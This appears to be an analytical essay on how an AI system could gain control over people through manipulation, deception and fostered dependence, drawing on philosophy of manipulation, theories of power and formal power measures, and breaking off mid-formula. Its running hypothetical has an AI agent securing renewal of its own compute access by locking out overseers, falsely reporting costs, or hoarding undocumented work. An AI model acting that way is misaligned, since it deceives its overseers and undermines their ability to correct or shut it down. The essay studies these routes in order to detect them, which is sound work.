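# Manipulation and Engineered Consent as a Route to Control by AI

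## Force, consent and the route between them

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, whereas force overrides their choice and honest argument informs it. This matters to AI safety because control over people does not require force. Even if people could switch an AI system off at any moment, it would still control them if it could reliably get them to decide against it. It could deceive them, exploit known weaknesses in how people judge, or make itself so hard to do without that nobody wants to switch it off.

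The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), on which more than 100 experts advised, counts manipulative content among the things that might help AI systems evade oversight if people began to lose control of them. Most of its discussion concerns the more immediate problem of people using AI to manipulate other people, and it reports only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is yet widespread or effective outside the laboratory. The worry that AI systems could use manipulation to escape control is therefore partly an extrapolation. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from older fields, where writers have sometimes used the same word to mean different things.

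### The terms

Control is the ability to determine what another party does or decides, whatever that party would otherwise have chosen. A parent who keeps the only car key controls whether a teenager drives tonight. The sociologist Max Weber, quoted in Athenarium's *The rule of three*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will "despite resistance". This definition fits the parent well enough, but it is a poorer fit for someone who has arranged matters so that nobody resists.

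Coercion means getting someone to comply through force or threats that leave them no acceptable alternative. A mugger's victim, for example, can keep the wallet only by risking being stabbed. Coercion is usually open, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses this to distinguish it from manipulation, which the paper describes as relying on covert tactics.

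Rational persuasion is influencing someone with reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. A mechanic who shows a customer a worn brake pad is persuading rationally, because the customer can look at the pad, ask what a new one costs, and drive away. The definition concerns only the process, so rational persuasion can still lead to harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal, but the child is allergic to one of the ingredients and the person has no way of knowing.

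Manipulation bypasses or corrupts a person's judgement without removing their options. Someone who makes a friend feel guilty about an old quarrel before asking him for a loan is manipulating him, though the friend can still say no. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding", and contrast it with honest argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs. They add that researchers disagree about where the line falls. The loan example shows one reason for the disagreement, since the friend may know that he feels guilty and why. El-Sayed and colleagues account for such cases with a distinction from bioethics. Influence can bypass reason by working outside a person's awareness, or counter reason by stirring up an emotion the person notices but gives way to.

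Deception is intentionally causing a false belief, whether by false statements or by other means, such as winding back a car's odometer and saying nothing about mileage. This definition is hard to apply to AI systems because nobody has settled whether they have intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid the question. They call a system deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and they ask whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. One of their examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*, which made no statements but learned to send troops towards one place to distract from an attack elsewhere. On this definition, a single wrong answer is only an error, because deception requires a pattern that serves some outcome.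 El-Sayed and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation and point out that much manipulation doesn't involve it, as when someone makes a friend feel guilty without causing them to believe anything false.

Cultivated dependence is reliance that a system or its maker has fostered and that makes the system hard to refuse or leave. Reliance alone is ordinary and mostly harmless. A bookkeeper cultivates dependence when she files a company's records under a scheme that only she understands and always finds a reason not to train a deputy. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which AI products that developers had optimised for user engagement, including some companion chatbots, fostered psychological dependence. They treat this as a harm that can occur without anyone intending it. Park and colleagues use the term "enfeeblement" for a slower version, in which flattering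 and agreeable systems lull people into handing over more and more decisions.

Genuine consent is agreement by someone who is competent, adequately informed and free to refuse. The standard example is a patient who signs a consent form after a surgeon explains the operation, its risks and the alternatives, and who could have refused. Engineered consent is agreement that an influencer produces by undermining one of those conditions, even though the person still outwardly agrees. For example, the surgeon could get the patient to sign the same form by not mentioning a safer treatment.

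Influence can fall between rational persuasion and coercion without being manipulative. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (Cardiff University, 2024) gives the example of someone who dresses smartly for a job interview. This influences the panel without argument or threat, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulative. The example is a good reason to reject the view, held by writers on advertising and medical ethics in the 1980s, that manipulation fills all the space between persuasion and coercion. Other cases in that space look worse, such as an online subscription that takes one click to start and a long search through menus to cancel. The company offers customers no reasons to stay, doesn't lie to them and lets them cancel, but the design relies on their habits and inattention.

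Real influence is also mixed. The fitness coach in El-Sayed and colleagues' example cites sound evidence that exercise is beneficial and shames the client about his body in the same session. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) found that existing notions of manipulation vary along four dimensions (the influencer's incentives, intent, covertness, and the harm done) and that there is no consensus definition. The rival theories disagree about which of these is essential, but they all draw the distinction that matters for control, between influence that leaves a person's judgement working and influence that does not.

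### Where the phrase comes from

Edward Bernays, an American who had helped to found the profession of public relations, popularised the phrase in 1947 with *The Engineering of Consent*. He meant using an engineer's approach, based on thorough knowledge of the situation and tested techniques, to get people to support ideas and programmes. He saw this as "the very essence of the democratic process, the freedom to persuade and suggest", and the alternative he had in mind was authoritarian government, which does not seek consent.

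Bernays's method is recognisably that of a modern campaign. The engineer of consent plans his budget and staff, masters the subject, sets his objectives, and studies the public to learn "why and how it acts". This research should reveal people's conscious and subconscious motives, and the words and pictures that affect them. He then picks themes that appeal to those motives, works through leaders whom groups already trust, and creates events that newspapers will report as news. Bernays insisted that the engineer gather facts and evidence before starting, and his examples include a Red Cross appeal and the effort to cut deaths from tuberculosis.

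None of this requires lying, and much of it is well-organized rational persuasion. The difficulty is that Bernays was willing to seek consent without understanding. He wrote that the average American adult had only six years of schooling, and that a leader facing a crisis often could not wait for people to arrive at even a general understanding. In such cases the leader should bring them to "socially constructive" goals anyway, while using education to spread as much understanding as possible. For Bernays, the worth of the goal justified this. But as the example of the patient and the surgeon shows, genuine consent depends on the condition of the person agreeing, and a worthy goal does not make up for a failure in that condition. The narrower sense of "engineered consent" uses Bernays's phrase without his justification.

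Bernays warned that demagogues could use the techniques as successfully as anyone, and that the responsible leader would have to outmanoeuvre them. Two decades earlier, in *Manipulating Public Opinion*, Bernays (1928) had argued that a manipulator who teaches the public how to ask for what it wants is protecting the public against his own possible aggressiveness. He was therefore relying on two safeguards, rival persuaders and an audience that learns. Both were at least plausible for mass campaigns, which anyone could read and answer.

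They are less plausible for a conversation with an AI system. El-Sayed and colleagues treat persuasion by such systems as a new kind of risk for three reasons. The system can adjust its approach to each reply, it can use a long acquaintance to influence someone in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of the exchanges. Bernays needed surveys, interviews and a staff to learn what moved his public, and his opponents could see the resulting posters. When an AI system advises one person in private, there may be no opponent who can see what it says.

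### Older divisions of power

The idea that people can be ruled without hurting or paying them is much older than AI, and social scientists have often divided power into three kinds to account for it. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith did so in 1983. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) describes his three kinds as condign power, which works by physical force and punishment, compensatory power, which works by inducement and reward, and conditioned power, which works by belief. Under conditioned power, submission "becomes the higher preference of those submitting". Persuasion and education can cultivate that preference deliberately, or the surrounding culture can instil it by making submission seem normal and proper. Galbraith thought that neither those who exercise conditioned power nor those subject to it need be aware of it.

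Kenneth Boulding, an economist who helped to found peace research, divided power in a similar way in 1989, into threat, exchange and love. Irenees, a website on peace-building, gives the formula for a threat as "You do something I want or I will do something you don't want". In an exchange, each side does something for the other. Love, a term that *Threat, Trade, and Love* also uses in tribute to Boulding's triad, is broader than affection. Gleditsch, in *Reflections on Kenneth Boulding's Three Faces of Power*, explains it as getting people to act through identification, respect or legitimacy. Boulding held that one kind of power is normally not enough by itself, and that love often matters more than threat. Armies, for example, exist to threaten, but they fight well only if their members will work together.

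Boulding's scheme is useful for studying AI because it shows that an actor with no weapons can be powerful. Gleditsch mentions the Pope, whom Stalin reputedly dismissed for having no military units. But Boulding's and Galbraith's schemes are both limited because the third category in each does not separate genuine from engineered consent. Galbraith's conditioned power includes both the honest teacher and the propagandist, and Boulding's love does not distinguish earned loyalty from contrived loyalty.

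The distinction between soft and hard power, which researchers have applied directly to AI, has the same problem. Park and colleagues suggest that an AI system pursuing some goal of its own might seek power over people, because people can keep it running and supply it with resources. It could use soft power, which works through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion, as with AI companions, AI-led religions and AI-run media campaigns. It could also use hard power, which works through coercion and negative persuasion, including violence, threats of violence and economic coercion. They argue that deception promotes both kinds of power, because it helps to win people over and also helps to win battles, as when Iraq set out decoys and model tanks in the First Gulf War. Evidence that a system has deceived someone therefore does not show which kind of power it is using. Soft power is also not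 necessarily a sign that anything is wrong, since an adviser whom people follow for her record of good advice has it too.

### The committee

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a committee meets every quarter to decide whether to renew an AI agent's access to computing resources. The agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and it stops without access. The committee may want to finish a project, which requires renewing access, or to hold down spending, which requires ending it. The agent could get its renewal in any of four ways.

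An AI that changes an organization's passwords and permissions so that nobody can end its access is using force, even though nobody gets hurt. The members can still meet and vote, but their vote has no effect.

The agent might have reported truthfully how much work remained and what another quarter would cost. The members would then have checked the figures, decided that the project was worth the money and renewed the agent's access. If they had cared more about holding spending down, they would have ended its access after reading the same report.

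The agent might instead have falsely reported that renewal is free. Even a committee that wants to save money would then have no reason to refuse, and it would vote for spending it wants to avoid.

In the last version, the agent doesn't lie. Over several months it takes on the scheduling, then the record-keeping, then the first draft of every decision. It leaves no notes that a successor could use, and the staff who used to do this work fall out of practice. At the end of the quarter, the members want to renew. They know what renewal costs, and if asked, they would sincerely say they want it.

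The false report and the fostered reliance both belong to the third route, between force and honest cooperation. The false report is easier to condemn because the members were wrong about a fact, the cost. Fostered reliance is harder to condemn because a useful assistant also becomes hard to replace, and the members might say, with some justification, that they have simply learned how good the agent is. To answer that they were manipulated, an outsider must claim to know what they would really want, and such claims have long been contested. The political theorist Steven Lukes held that the powerful can shape other people's desires against their interests. Critics replied, as Social Theory Applied recounts, that somebody must then decide what those interests are, which risks replacing domination with paternalism. One of them, David West, proposed examining how people come to form their interests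 and whether someone has intruded on that process. For the committee, this would mean examining the months before the vote, including the missing notes, more closely than the vote itself.

The vote is nonetheless what most institutions examine. Gleditsch observes that people often accept a decision, whatever its content, because they consider the process behind it fair. A committee that renews because of a false report or fostered reliance has followed its process exactly, and its minutes will look like those of the committee that heard the truth. All four stories end in renewal, and three of them in a freely cast vote, so telling all four apart requires evidence beyond the outcome and the vote.

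## What makes consent engineered and not genuine

Anyone who investigates the months before the committee's vote needs to know what would make its agreement defective. Much of the early work on this problem comes from medical ethics, because doctors have to know which kinds of influence invalidate a patient's consent. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle reports that medical ethicists widely accept that manipulation undermines consent, but that they too disagree about what counts as manipulation.

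### Four accounts of manipulation

Noggle himself proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards to meet. A belief should be true, a desire should be for something the person has reason to want, and an emotion should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make one of these fall short of its standard. Shakespeare's Iago, the model case, gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions, and Noggle's account explains why these all seem to be parts of one wrong. It also covers the agent's false report to the committee.

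In Noggle's account, the standards are the influencer's own. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, regards it as the most significant attempt to clarify the concept, and calls it influencer-centered because it focuses on what the influencer intends. On this account, a doctor who frightens a patient with a nonexistent danger that he sincerely believes in isn't manipulating her, because he thinks she ought to feel afraid. Philosophers who think manipulation depends on a real fault, whatever the influencer believes, could conclude that he is manipulating her.

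Nagging is a harder case for Noggle. A teenager can nag a parent for a new phone without causing any false belief or unsuitable emotion, yet most people would call the nagging manipulative. In a 2025 book, Noggle replies that such pressure works when people act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. The parent thinks the phone is a bad idea and buys it anyway. This reply covers many cases, but a parent might also sensibly decide that a month of quiet is worth the price of a phone, and it is hard to say what mistake that parent has made.

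Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, object to Noggle's account with two stories about a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends parade the finest martinis in front of him until he gives in. They have made him want something he has reason to avoid, but he could see what they were doing, and the decision was his. In the other, friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know he will see them, and he stays sober, as he thinks he should. None of his beliefs or desires has got worse, but he would still feel manipulated if he found out why the articles had appeared.

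The difference, they argue, is that the second group hid its influence. They define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decisions. Manipulators may exploit weaknesses or target individuals, and targeting makes manipulation more worrying, but neither is necessary. They apply this definition to the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber's demand maps were manipulative because they mixed current demand with predictions, which misled drivers about where they would earn more. Uber also kept drivers working by lining up the next ride before the current one ended, but drivers could see how that worked, so it was not obviously manipulative, whatever else was wrong with it.

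The usual counterexamples to this definition are guilt trips and nagging, which the target nearly always notices. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who notices such pressure was coerced if he could not resist it, and merely acted on bad reasons if he could. This reply keeps the definition simple but creates a serious problem. It puts the friend who lends money out of guilt in the same category as the customer who looks at a worn brake pad, although only the customer has learned anything about his decision.

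Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, sees manipulation as a kind of carelessness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, a manipulator chooses a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person reasons to do what the manipulator wants. An honest persuader also wants to succeed, but would give up a method that worked by obscuring those reasons. Klenk's account explains how a company can manipulate its customers even if nobody there wants to trick them. The company might test forty versions of its cancellation page and keep whichever loses the fewest customers, without anyone asking why that version works.

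One problem with the account is that it seems to make the job applicant in a smart suit a manipulator if he doesn't care whether the suit shows the panel anything true about him. The account also differs from the hidden-influence view on the friends who posted the articles about alcohol. If they chose those articles because the articles contained good reasons not to drink, they were secretive but not careless about reasons.

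In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of a property company that gets prospective tenants to focus on the monthly rent and ignore electricity, water and repairs, which are expensive. The example fits his earlier proposal that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The rent may be accurate, but the company presents it in a way that discourages tenants from adding up the total.

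It is hard to say how much engagement of a person's reflection is sufficient. Sunstein allows that manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping. But Susser and colleagues point out that if the police were right to engage the kidnapper's reflection so little, they seem to have engaged it sufficiently, so on Sunstein's definition they did not manipulate him. This is awkward for anyone who wants to define manipulation before judging whether it is wrong. Sunstein now doubts that any single definition will cover every case of manipulation, and offers two quite different accounts.

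### Power without a manipulative act

All four accounts depend on something an influencer did to a particular person. The committee may have come to rely on the agent without any such act, because the agent took over one chore at a time, each of which somebody was glad to give up.

Someone can get his way without changing what the decision-maker believes, as in an example of Joel Rudinow's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A malingerer wants a bed in a psychiatric ward, so he convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules force her to admit him. The malingerer deceived the officer, but he only changed the psychiatrist's situation. An agent that leaves no notes for a successor changes the committee's situation in a similar way. The members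 can be right about everything and still find that renewal is the only practical choice.

Theories of power suit such cases better than theories of manipulation. In 1974, Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power: winning an open dispute, keeping a dispute off the agenda, and shaping people's desires. In the committee, the first would mean that the agent's supporters outvote its critics. The second would mean that the agent, which by now drafts the papers, leaves out the item on cheaper alternatives. The third would mean that nobody proposes such an item because the agent has shaped the members' desires so that they no longer want an alternative.

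Silence is poor evidence of either contentment or manipulation, because people may not complain when they are content or when someone else has shaped what they want. Critics can also be too quick to see manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sarah Skwire's complaint about two economists who wrote a book on manipulative marketing. She thought they had inferred manipulation because consumers, many of them poorer than the economists, made choices the economists considered irrational. Both problems are reasons to examine how people came to want something, as West proposed.

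Jon Elster showed that people's wants can adjust to their circumstances without anyone manipulating them. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, in which people stop wanting what they cannot have through a process they neither choose nor notice. He contrasted it with learning from experience, and treated reversibility as one way to tell the two apart. A fox that merely adapted will probably like grapes again once it can reach them, while a fox that tasted them and found them sour will not. The committee could run a similar test by working with a competent replacement for the agent for a month. If the members' attachment to the agent disappears, it was probably an adjustment to having no alternative. If they still want the agent back, they may well have learned how good it is.

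On Philip Pettit's theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him live as he likes for years. The slave is still unfree, because everything depends on the master's continuing goodwill. An agent that holds the committee's only usable records is in a position comparable to the master's, even if it has always handed them over on request. But Pettit's test applies to the relationship, not to particular agreements made within it. The slave can sincerely agree with his master about what to plant in the garden, without anything having corrupted his judgement.

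A structural critique of automated influence, meaning systems that collect people's data and use it to target attempts to change their behaviour, gives reason to doubt that consent has much moral force when there is no reasonable alternative to it. Suppose a website can infer private facts about its visitors from how they browse, and needs detailed data from only a fifth of them to train its model. Once that fifth has agreed, the others gain almost nothing by refusing, because the model can make the same inferences from the little they cannot avoid revealing. They can refuse effectively only by staying away, and if most websites work like this, that means giving up the internet. Visitors who click "I agree" therefore have no reasonable alternative, even though nobody has threatened or necessarily deceived them.

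The critique also explains stochastic manipulation. Most targeted messages have little chance of changing a given person's behaviour, but across a population they can shift the total by a fraction of a percentage point, which is enough to settle a close election. If the committee's agent also worked for 999 other committees, and its way of writing reports made each of the 1,000 one percentage point more likely to renew, it would gain ten extra renewals on average. No committee could tell whether it was one of the ten, and an investigator who examined them one at a time would probably find nothing.

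### Three tests

These theories suggest three tests for an agreement. It passes the disclosure test if it would survive the person learning exactly how the influencer had obtained it. This test comes from the example of the martini drinker, who would feel differently about his evening if he knew why he had seen those articles. The agreement passes the endorsement test if the person would, on reflection, accept the process that led to it. Susser and colleagues think of autonomy this way. In their view, autonomous people don't examine every step they take, but if asked, they can give a rough account of their reasons and stand behind it. The agreement passes the exit test if the person could still withdraw and bear the consequences. This test draws on Pettit's work and on the structural critique, both of which concern people's position more than what they have been told.

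Applied to the committee, the tests give these results:

| How the agent got its renewal | Disclosure | Endorsement | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful report | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| False report | Fail, if members wanted to save money | Fail | Pass |
| Fostered reliance | Often a pass by the time of the vote | Disputed | Fail |
| Changed passwords | No agreement to test | No agreement to test | Fail |

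The false report fails the disclosure test if the members wanted to hold down spending, since they would change their vote on learning the true cost. But if they wanted above all to finish the project and would have renewed at any likely price, their agreement survives disclosure even though the agent lied to them. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do, which the lie did not do. Susser and colleagues would still object to the lie, because they hold that manipulation interferes with how someone decides, whatever the outcome. The endorsement test reflects their view, since few people would on reflection accept a decision process that included being lied to.

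The same false report passes the exit test because the members can still end the agent's access next quarter. An investigator who asked only about exit would miss the lie.

Fostered reliance creates the reverse problem. Someone could tell the members everything just before the vote, including that the agent had left no notes, and they might be furious but renew anyway because the project would stall without the agent. By then the agent has made them dependent on it, and disclosure doesn't undo that. If they had known in the first month, they could have asked for notes and trained a deputy. A fair disclosure test has to be based on what people would have done if they had known in time to act.

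The hidden-influence view also has to settle how much must be disclosed, which Sunstein raised as an objection. He asked whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that are usually sound, and that an influence is hidden in the relevant sense when it violates those assumptions. Smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there, but they would be right to feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put them there to get people to drink instead of smoking. The committee's members can likewise assume that somebody else could use the records an assistant keeps. They need to know if that assumption is false, as it is here, but they don't need an explanation of how habits form.

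One weakness of the endorsement test is that it can approve influences that still seem manipulative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She might well thank him afterwards, but it still seems that he should have found an honest way to help if there was one.

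The other weakness is more serious when the influence is slow, because the person reflecting on the process has already been shaped by it. If Lukes is right about the third dimension of power, the people it affects most will endorse it most warmly. Asking what the committee would have thought at the start of the year avoids this problem, but those members had not yet seen the agent's work and might have rejected it out of ignorance. Elster's check helps because it relies on what people do when their options change, not on the opinion of the earlier or later committee.

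### Dependence that people welcome

The three tests give the most sharply different results when reliance is both useful and welcome. Suppose the agent had kept excellent notes, done the scheduling better than the staff ever did, and warned the members in the first month that people would get out of practice, and the members had thought about it and agreed. A year later, they are happy with the arrangement and cannot manage without the agent. Their agreement survives disclosure and they endorse how they came to it, but they can't leave without serious disruption.

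A defender of the agent could reply that people often delegate. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. Other people would rather hire the decorator, and that choice is just as much their own. It would be strange to say that the committee didn't freely hand over its scheduling just because it came to rely on the arrangement.

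The exit test alone is too broad. A hospital can't do without electricity, but hardly anyone thinks that its power company has engineered its consent to the bill. Two further questions make the test more useful.

Whether a committee's consent to keep using an AI agent is genuine depends partly on why stopping would be hard. Suppose the staff needed five days a month for scheduling and records before the agent arrived, and now need none. If they would go back to five days without it, the committee would only be losing a benefit, which is no evidence of a trap because the same is true of giving up anything useful. If they would now need fifteen, because nobody remembers how the work was done, the extra ten days are a penalty for having used the agent at all, and should worry the committee.

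The other question is who can make that penalty larger, and whether anyone can stop them. If an agent could have written notes and did not, it made itself harder to leave than its usefulness required, which is good evidence of engineered consent. If the difficulty is an unavoidable result of doing the job well, it seems wrong to say the members were manipulated. Pettit's worry remains even then, because the committee is poorly placed to refuse whatever the agent's maker asks for next. The hospital's dependence on its power company is less troubling because regulators can limit what the company does with its position. Welcome dependence of this kind is better described as a vulnerability than as a failure of consent, though an agent can later use that vulnerability to engineer consent.

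### Whether all influence lies on a continuum

Some philosophers deny that manipulation is a separate route between force and honest persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joel Feinberg, who arranged ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force, from compulsion to simple requests. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it and could refuse, but she takes it because refusing would be awkward. If manipulation is only moderate pressure, then an AI system that manipulates people is using a mild form of force.

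Much manipulation involves no pressure, which is a problem for this view. The agent's false report pressed the members no harder than a truthful one would have, so a scale of pressure would put the two reports in the same place. Sapir Handelman and others have suggested adding dimensions to account for trickery. Susser and colleagues reject the scale altogether, because people who are persuaded or coerced know what is happening and can explain why they acted, and manipulation lacks this feature. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint can say why he did it, as can a man convinced by a good argument. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024) also describes the continuum model as inadequate, especially for digital influence.

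A subtler version of the objection is that even with enough dimensions, no clear boundary separates manipulation from other influence. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, which an influence can have to varying degrees. He counts many harmless things as manipulation, including using non-rational means to put an insecure person at ease, and denies that manipulation is typically bad.

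Cohen is probably right about the boundary, but his view still leaves clear cases at each end, just as people can tell noon from midnight without knowing exactly when evening begins. Consent can be more or less engineered, so an investigator should not give a slightly slanted report the same verdict as an outright lie.

Defenders of nudges (small changes to how a choice appears that steer people without removing options) make the related argument that some slant is inevitable, so choosing one deliberately isn't manipulative. A surgeon, for example, has to describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and patients are more likely to accept it on the first description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man riding a packed subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to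 bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, an AI agent has to put the facts in its report in some order, but that doesn't justify choosing whichever order gets the agent renewed.

### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

Noggle defines manipulation as a kind of attempt, and Susser and colleagues require that someone intend to hide the influence. If AI systems have no intentions, then on either account they can't manipulate anyone, though people can still use them to manipulate others.

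Some algorithms seem to manipulate people without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts on a website's users and keeps those that increase some behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. It may well end up with a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it. One response is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and another is to keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates. Jessica Pepp and colleagues allow that machines manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls their influence "manipulation-like". Klenk's account needs less adjustment than most, because the algorithm selects designs only for effectiveness, regardless of whether they reveal reasons. The designers can also be blamed for not taking enough care.

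Human cases had already cast doubt on the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she feels neglect her. The gifts are plausibly an attempt to make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious intention to do that. Small children also manipulate their parents long before they can form the elaborate intentions that some theories require. With generative AI, well-meaning people may also manipulate others without knowing it. Work from Cardiff University calls this unwitting manipulation, and explains that the rules by which such systems tend to influence people may differ from the rules people consider important for good influence.

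The dispute over intention matters less for judging consent than it seems to, because whether the members were adequately informed depends on what they knew. If the report they were given wrongly described renewal as free, they were not adequately informed, whether or not the agent meant to mislead them. Intention matters more for deciding whom to blame.

But dropping intention altogether would go too far, because a misprint can also leave a committee misinformed without engineering its consent. The difference lies in why the false figure appeared. Suppose the agent's training rewarded it for renewals, and reports that understated costs got more of them. Then the false figure is there because of its effect on committees, as a misprint is not, and similar figures will probably appear in later reports. Park and colleagues' definition of deception draws much the same distinction.

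Susser and colleagues partly take this approach themselves. Proving that someone was manipulated requires evidence of both the influencer's intentions and the effect on the target. Because that evidence is often unavailable, they prefer to study manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. An investigator could study the agent's reports the same way. If the agent understates costs less often when training stops rewarding renewals, that is good evidence that the reward caused the understatement, and the investigator can reach this conclusion without first deciding whether the agent has a mind.

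## What formal measures of power register

The disclosure, endorsement and exit tests all depend on someone's judgement about what the committee knew, what it would accept on reflection, and how badly it would manage without the agent. A formula for power would be easier to apply consistently, and engineers could build it into a monitoring tool or an AI system's objectives. Researchers have proposed several. POWER measures how much an AI agent can achieve. Empowerment, individual power and goal revelation can measure how much control people keep when they deal with an AI agent.

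In the committee example, all three human measures distinguish force from honest agreement, and two also detect deception if whoever calculates them has allowed for it. None of the four measures distinguishes a committee that honestly wants to renew from one whose preferences the agent has shaped.

### The agent's power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with most goals a person might have. Someone who is tied up has little power because he can pursue hardly any of them.

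They work with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states of the world by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is from the agent's point of view. POWER is the agent's average success across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R is a randomly chosen reward function, and E is the average over reward functions. V* is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted as well as possible for R, with rewards counting for less the later they come. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less, and there is almost no discounting when γ is close to 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The fraction at the front turns the total into something like a reward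 per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose that renewing its access lets the committee's agent choose among four final outcomes, such as four uses of the computing resources, and that ending its access leaves only one. Each outcome's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. With renewed access, the agent picks the outcome with the highest reward. The highest of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the agent's POWER is 4/5, or 0.8. Without access, it has only one outcome, and its POWER is 0.5. As discounting vanishes, the rewards the agent collects along the way stop mattering, so these figures hold however many steps it takes to reach its final outcome.

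The same set-up shows why an agent might want renewal whatever its goals. Each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and four of them require access, so 80% of these random reward functions favour renewal. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. Their theorems are about optimal behaviour, which real systems may not approach, and the researchers make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

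### The committee's power

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent, whether an animal, a person or a machine, can influence what it later perceives. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain the idea with a corkscrew in *Empowerment* (2013). Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment quantifies this preparedness without reference to any particular task.

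The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a single step, *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives this formula:

Empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of I(A; S′ | s)

A is the person's action and S′ is what the person perceives next. I(A; S′ | s) is the mutual information between them, meaning the average amount someone would learn about the action by seeing the result. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person could produce. A light switch gives 1 bit, and a pair of switches gives 2.

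Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures potential influence. Someone who never touches the switch still has 1 bit, and so does someone who doesn't know which position turns the light on. The second case matters for deception because a deceived person may have plenty of influence and use it badly.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear connection with attaining goals. Their alternative starts from C(s, g), the chance that a person in state s would attain goal g if they pursued it. A goal is just a set of states that the person might want the world to be in. Individual power combines these chances:

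Individual power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, which makes reliable success count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can be sure of getting whichever of two prizes they choose has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible prizes, has at best a one-half chance of getting any given prize, and so has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

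Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. If there are k possible outcomes, a person who can bring about whichever one they choose has log₂ k bits, and a person whose outcome is decided at random has −log₂ k bits. Oddly, a fixed outcome scores higher than a random one. If a coin toss decided whether the agent kept its access, the committee would have −1 bit, compared with 0 bits when the agent forces renewal.

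Individual power also depends on how people actually behave, including the mistakes they make. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is ten times as likely to pick the option he wants as each of the others. By Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2, his individual power is highest with nine options, because beyond that the added mistakes outweigh the benefit of more choice. Empowerment would keep rising with every option added. Calculating individual power therefore requires a model of the person, in addition to the model of the world that both measures require.

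Goal revelation takes the position of an observer who knows which goals a person might have but not which one he does have. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define it as the amount the observer learns by watching events:

Goal revelation(s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s)

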